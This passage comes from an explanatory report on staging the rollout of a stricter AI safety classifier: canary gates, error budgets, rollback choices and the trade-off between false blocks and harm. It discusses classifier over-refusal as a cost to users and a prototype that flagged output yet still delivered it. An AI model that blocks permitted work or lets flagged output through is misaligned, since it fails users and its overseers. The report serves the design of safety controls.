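| 10% of traffic | Task completion, by user group | Another 10%, new version in shadow mode | 280,000 sessions per group, 14 days | Fall under 0.5 points overall, and under 50 points where the versions disagree | Control's owner and product lead |
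| 50% of traffic | Complaints and appeals | The other 50% | About 100 complaints, 28 days | Complaints per false block less than double the old version's, no unexplained serious report | Control's owner and product lead |
| All traffic | False blocks against the monthly limit | Old version in shadow mode | Continuous | Monthly rate under 0.1% | Engineer on duty |

The measure used to decide each gate changes between stages because each measure needs a different amount of time and traffic. In shadow mode, the new version doesn't withhold any answers from users, so it can't affect task completion. It should flag about 509 requests a day for blocking, or 0.051%, so its overall false-block rate would be under 0.1% even if every flag were a mistake. Reviewers still need to check the flagged requests from specialist groups, whose false-block rates can be far above the average.

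The 1% canary receives about 417 requests in its first hour. That is enough to reveal a fault that breaks 5% of requests, because about 21 would fail, but too few to detect a small fall in task completion. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* likewise reserves this phase for severe problems, such as five times as many crashes, and leaves subtler measures to later stages. A full day brings the sample to 10,000 and includes the busiest hours, which matter because Google warns that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. Google also says that when a system processes long jobs, the canary should last at least as long as one of them, so an assistant that runs seven-hour overnight jobs needs at least seven hours at this stage, however many requests it handles.

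Even a good canary will miss many incidents. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice.

At 10% of traffic, the operator can measure task completion, mainly in the sessions where the two versions disagree. If the whole product has 250 such sessions a day, each group has 25. If a block cuts completion in these sessions from 80% to 40%, the operator needs about 315 sessions per group, or 13 days of data, to show that the fall is below the 50-point limit. This would rule out the possibility that a block nearly always ends the task. If ten of the 25 daily sessions belong to chemists, two weeks of data will give an estimate of the fall for them to within about ten points either way. To narrow that margin, the operator could enrol a larger share of chemists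 or keep them at this stage for longer.

Complaints take weeks to accumulate. If 1% of false blocks lead to a complaint and each version handles half the traffic, the old version will produce about 28 complaints in four weeks and the new one about 70. The new version is expected to draw more complaints because it makes more false blocks, so the gate compares complaints per false block. A higher rate would suggest that the new blocks are more damaging or harder to get around. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that unhappy people may be the only ones who answer feedback requests, but that bias matters less here because both groups share it.

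Every stage also needs a test of whether the control still stops what it should, because a version that has stopped working would pass every gate for user harm. The operator can send 500 known harmful requests through both versions and require the new one to catch at least as many as the old one, as well as every item on a shorter list of flagrant cases. During live stages, the operator should send the flagrant cases from test accounts every hour and check the answers that come back as well as the log entries, because Anthropic's prototype sometimes flagged an answer and still delivered more of it. Some of the 500 requests should be new each time, in case the old ones are now in the training data.

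The control's owner and the product lead should both have to approve any expansion at the stages that affect users for longest. The engineer on duty should be able to stop an expansion or restore the previous version without asking anyone, but turning off all versions of the control should require approval from both the owner and the product lead. Reviewers should not work for the owner or the product lead, because a team with a false-block target has a reason to judge doubtful blocks correct. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the general problem that measures become less reliable once people are under pressure to meet them.

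Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. That is practical for the one-day stage but not for the six weeks that follow. During those weeks, the operator can roll out any unrelated change to the same share of each group. If someone replaces the model, the team should repeat the earlier tests, because the safety control may behave differently with the new one.

### Error budgets and burn rates

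The 0.1% limit can also serve as an error budget, the number of failures an operator accepts over a set period. Google uses such budgets to decide when to release more changes to a service. The operator sets a target share of requests that should succeed, and the budget is the remainder. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a 99.9% target, which allows 1,000 errors in 1,000,000 requests. The invented assistant handles 30 million requests in 30 days, so its limit allows 30,000 false blocks.

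Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains how to measure the speed at which a service uses up its budget:

burn rate = actual false-block rate ÷ allowed false-block rate

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. The new control's expected false-block rate of 0.05% gives a burn rate of 0.5. If a fault raised the false-block rate to 2%, the burn rate would be 20. At full traffic, the control would wrongly block 20,000 requests a day and exhaust the budget in 1.5 days. In a canary receiving 1% of traffic, it would wrongly block 200 a day, less than 1% of the month's budget.

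Those 200 blocks are easy to overlook in the product's total, so the operator has to calculate the burn rate from the canary's own traffic. Across all traffic, the rate would be only about 0.4.

Google recommends alarms at several speeds. In the table, "page" means someone must respond now, and "ticket" means someone should look within days. The last two columns apply Google's numbers to the invented assistant.

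| Alarm | Period | Burn rate | Share of budget used | False blocks at full traffic | False blocks in a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 hour | 14.4 | 2% | 600 | 6 |
| Page | 6 hours | 6 | 5% | 1,500 | 15 |
| Ticket | 3 days | 1 | 10% | 3,000 | 30 |

A false-block rate of 2% would set off the one-hour alarm after about 43 minutes. By then, the control would have wrongly blocked about 600 requests at full traffic, or six in the canary. Google also checks a second period, one-twelfth as long, so that the alarm stops soon after the fault ends.

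It advises against alarms that go off only after errors have continued without a break. An alarm that requires ten continuous minutes of errors would never go off during an outage that comes and goes every five minutes. Cloudflare's November outage initially followed a similar pattern.

These alarms need adjusting for a safety control. Reviewers can't judge 600 blocks within the hour, so the first alarm has to count all blocks, and reviewers then read a sample. Six blocks in a canary might come from one toxicologist rewording the same question, so the operator should count each user once. In an extreme case Google describes, a service has ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, so a single failure uses almost 14% of the 30-day budget. Google suggests pooling small services or adding artificial requests, though successful artificial requests can hide real users' failures.

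A generous budget creates the opposite problem. Suppose the operator accepts a 10% false-block rate for virologists because so many of their questions fall within the safety margin. The one-hour alarm would trigger only at a false-block rate of 144%, so it could not go off even if the control blocked every request. That group needs an alarm with a lower burn-rate threshold.

Thurgood's policy halts all releases except security fixes and those for top-priority problems once a service has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks. An operator can't copy that exception as it stands, because almost any stricter safety control could count as a security fix, and the budget would then never limit the changes that use it up. The exception should cover only changes that reduce false blocks and urgent changes that meet a separate rule.

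Other parts of the policy also transfer well. It requires a team to work on reliability if miscategorised errors have hidden a missed target, as happens when software logs a mistaken refusal as a success. It also requires a formal review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. For the assistant, 20% of the budget is 6,000 false blocks, which the 2% fault would reach in just over seven hours.

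Google Cloud (2018) recommends measuring the budget over a rolling period instead of resetting it each month. Otherwise, a fault on the 30th would have almost no consequences, while the same fault on the 2nd could halt changes for four weeks.

### Hold, narrow, roll back or withdraw a feature

When a gate fails, the operator has more choices than keeping the control or removing it.

| Response | When to use it |
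|---|---|
| Hold | The evidence is still inconclusive, data are missing, or a small change in a measure has no explanation |
| Narrow the control for one group | The product passes overall, but one identifiable group or kind of request exceeds its limit |
| Roll back to the previous version | A page-level alarm goes off, errors exceed their limit, the control misses what the old version caught, or a large decline has no explanation |
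| Keep the control and withdraw the risky feature | The strict version makes a feature nearly useless, and the older version would allow severe harm |

A hold has little downside because it keeps the current protection in force without harming more users. It suits a canary in which completion has fallen by 0.4 points, with a range of −0.1 to 0.9, since another week of data may show whether completion has really fallen. It is the wrong response to a severe fault because it leaves everyone already in the canary exposed to that fault.

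An unexplained improvement should also trigger a hold. If blocks suddenly halve in the canary but not in the comparison group, the control may have stopped running, and the known harmful requests will show this within minutes. If blocks double in both groups, the cause is more likely an attack or a shared fault than the new version.

Missing data should never count as a pass. If the assistant's complaint form breaks, a count of zero complaints isn't evidence that users are satisfied. If the log of blocks stops arriving, the operator should hold the rollout at once and, after an hour without data, return the canary to the old version, because the new one might be blocking everybody.

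When a control fails to return a decision, the right default depends on the potential harm. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends preserving function even if the system becomes "overly permissive". Cloudflare chose this default for its bot detector when no working file is available. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI instead tells developers to block the action when review is unavailable.

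Pauses need a time limit, perhaps two weeks. Google Cloud warns that if developers keep working during a long freeze, unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably lead to a series of broken releases. Three postponed revisions to a safety control, for example, might go out together, making it hard to tell which one was blocking chemists' requests.

Narrowing a control works when the operator can identify the affected group by something more reliable than what users say about themselves. OpenAI combined stronger safeguards for everyone with a trial of trusted access for people doing defensive security work. A narrower rule is a new version of the control, so it should return to replay and shadow mode, with extra harmful test requests of the kind it now treats more leniently. Otherwise, the operator might fix the false blocks by allowing the requests the control was supposed to stop.

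For unexpected faults, Google's rule is to roll back first and diagnose afterwards. This is good advice when a control is crashing the product. When a control works but is stricter than users would like, the operator usually has time to find out who is affected. A rollback should restore the last version that worked, not remove all protection. Rolling back during the 10% stage would let through about one extra harmful request every ten days.

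Withdrawing a feature makes sense when the danger comes mainly from something the product can do without. Suppose an assistant can send messages from a user's account. The strict control blocks 30% of legitimate messages, and the older one lets through too many scams. The operator could keep the strict control and switch off automatic sending, so that users copy the approved text and send it themselves. This is less convenient, but users keep the rest of the assistant. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 when it withheld its best model from most biology questions but allowed other work.

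### Comparing false blocks with harm

Behind all these gates is a judgement about how many false blocks the extra protection is worth. In principle, an operator should tighten the control if:

extra harmful requests caught × chance that each would lead to harm × cost of that harm > extra false blocks × cost of each

The assistant's stricter version adds 300 false blocks for each extra harmful request it catches. If a false block costs a user $2 in lost time, each extra catch costs $600. That would be worth paying to catch an attempted fraud that succeeds one time in ten and costs the victim $20,000, because each catch would prevent $2,000 of expected harm.

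The calculation is unreliable when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose the control is meant to prevent a biological attack that would cause $10 billion of damage. If a missed request has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the attack, stopping it is worth $10. If the chance is one in 10,000, stopping it is worth $1 million. At a cost of $600 per request stopped, the control is worthwhile only in the second case. Halving the false-block rate would lower that cost to $300, which hardly matters beside a 100,000-fold range in the benefit.

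Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem, because nearly all of the result comes from the most pessimistic estimate, which probably has the least evidence behind it. If the operator gives equal weight to one in a billion, one in 100 million and so on up to one in 10,000, the average benefit is about $185,000. That would justify 92,500 false blocks for one extra catch, or more than 9% of the assistant's daily requests. Doubling the assumed damage would justify blocking twice as many people.

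The comparison is still useful for some decisions. If two versions catch the same harmful requests, the operator should choose the one with fewer false blocks, however severe the harm would be. It can also calculate the chance of harm at which the control breaks even, here six in 100 million, and ask experts whether the real chance is clearly higher or lower. If they don't know, somebody has to make a judgement and write it down. The operator can set a limit on misses and minimise false blocks within it, or set a limit on false blocks and catch as much as possible, as Anthropic did with its January 2025 classifiers. A false-block limit is easier to enforce because false blocks are much easier to count than misses.

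Even the $2 is an average. A student blocked from getting an answer about photosynthesis may lose a minute, while a pharmacist blocked from checking a toxic dose may be trying to help a patient. Also, users bear the false blocks, while strangers may suffer the harm.

### Leaving people exposed during a pause

The main objection to these gates is that every day of testing or pausing leaves people without the better protection. The plan takes 53 days to reach everyone and lets through about 38 more harmful requests than giving everyone the stricter version on the first day would.

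But the old control would remain in force over those 53 days, and by itself would catch at least 424 of the 530 harmful requests. A rushed release can also do a lot of damage. OpenAI took four days to release a fix for its Codex reviewer. If the operator took as long to reverse a version with a 2% false-block rate, users would face 80,000 wrong blocks. Some might then switch the control off or move to a product without one, which would leave more people exposed.

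This reply is convincing for spam or rude text, but less so for the most dangerous requests, where 38 misses might be worse than 80,000 wrong blocks. It also depends on an old control being in place and the number of harmful requests staying the same. If attackers start sending 2,000 a day, the stricter version would catch 200 more a day than the old one, so a one-week hold would let through 1,400 harmful requests that the stricter version would have caught.

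An operator in that position can enforce the strict version first and narrow it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology control. This puts the burden of the uncertainty on users rather than on potential victims. The operator should still run the replay and a short canary beforehand, and set a date for the first review.

### Urgent changes

Google requires staged releases for "nonemergency" changes, and Cloudflare has long kept an exception for active attacks. Without a written definition, almost any safety change can sound like an emergency. An emergency exception should apply only if severe harm is happening, or is likely to happen before the normal stages finish, and the existing control does not prevent it. A legal order may also impose a deadline, as the US government's order did for Fable 5.

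Even then, the operator should replay the list of 200 routine requests, run the harmful test cases and try the control on live traffic for five minutes. These steps take well under an hour. The share of traffic matters because 1% for five minutes is only about 35 requests, so a fault that wrongly blocks 2% of requests would have a 50% chance of going unnoticed. With 10% of traffic, or about 350 requests, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Cloudflare could learn far more from 1% because it handles far more traffic.

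The exception should cover only the part of the change that stops the harm. It would not have covered the test tool that Cloudflare turned off in December 2025.

Two named people should approve an urgent release, and the previous version should stay ready to restore. Once everyone has the new control, there is no comparison group, so the previous version should keep running in shadow mode to identify the requests that only the new one blocks. At the expected rate, the new control will block about 21 requests in its first hour at full traffic, which one reviewer can read in full. If it blocks 200 instead, the reviewer can quickly tell whether they come from attackers or chemists.

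Within 72 hours, the same two people should decide whether to keep the control, narrow it or restore the old version. The control should not lapse automatically, since the attack may still be under way. If they keep it, they should carry out the shadow-mode review and task-completion comparison that it skipped. For the comparison, a small, randomly chosen group should return to the old version if the danger has passed.
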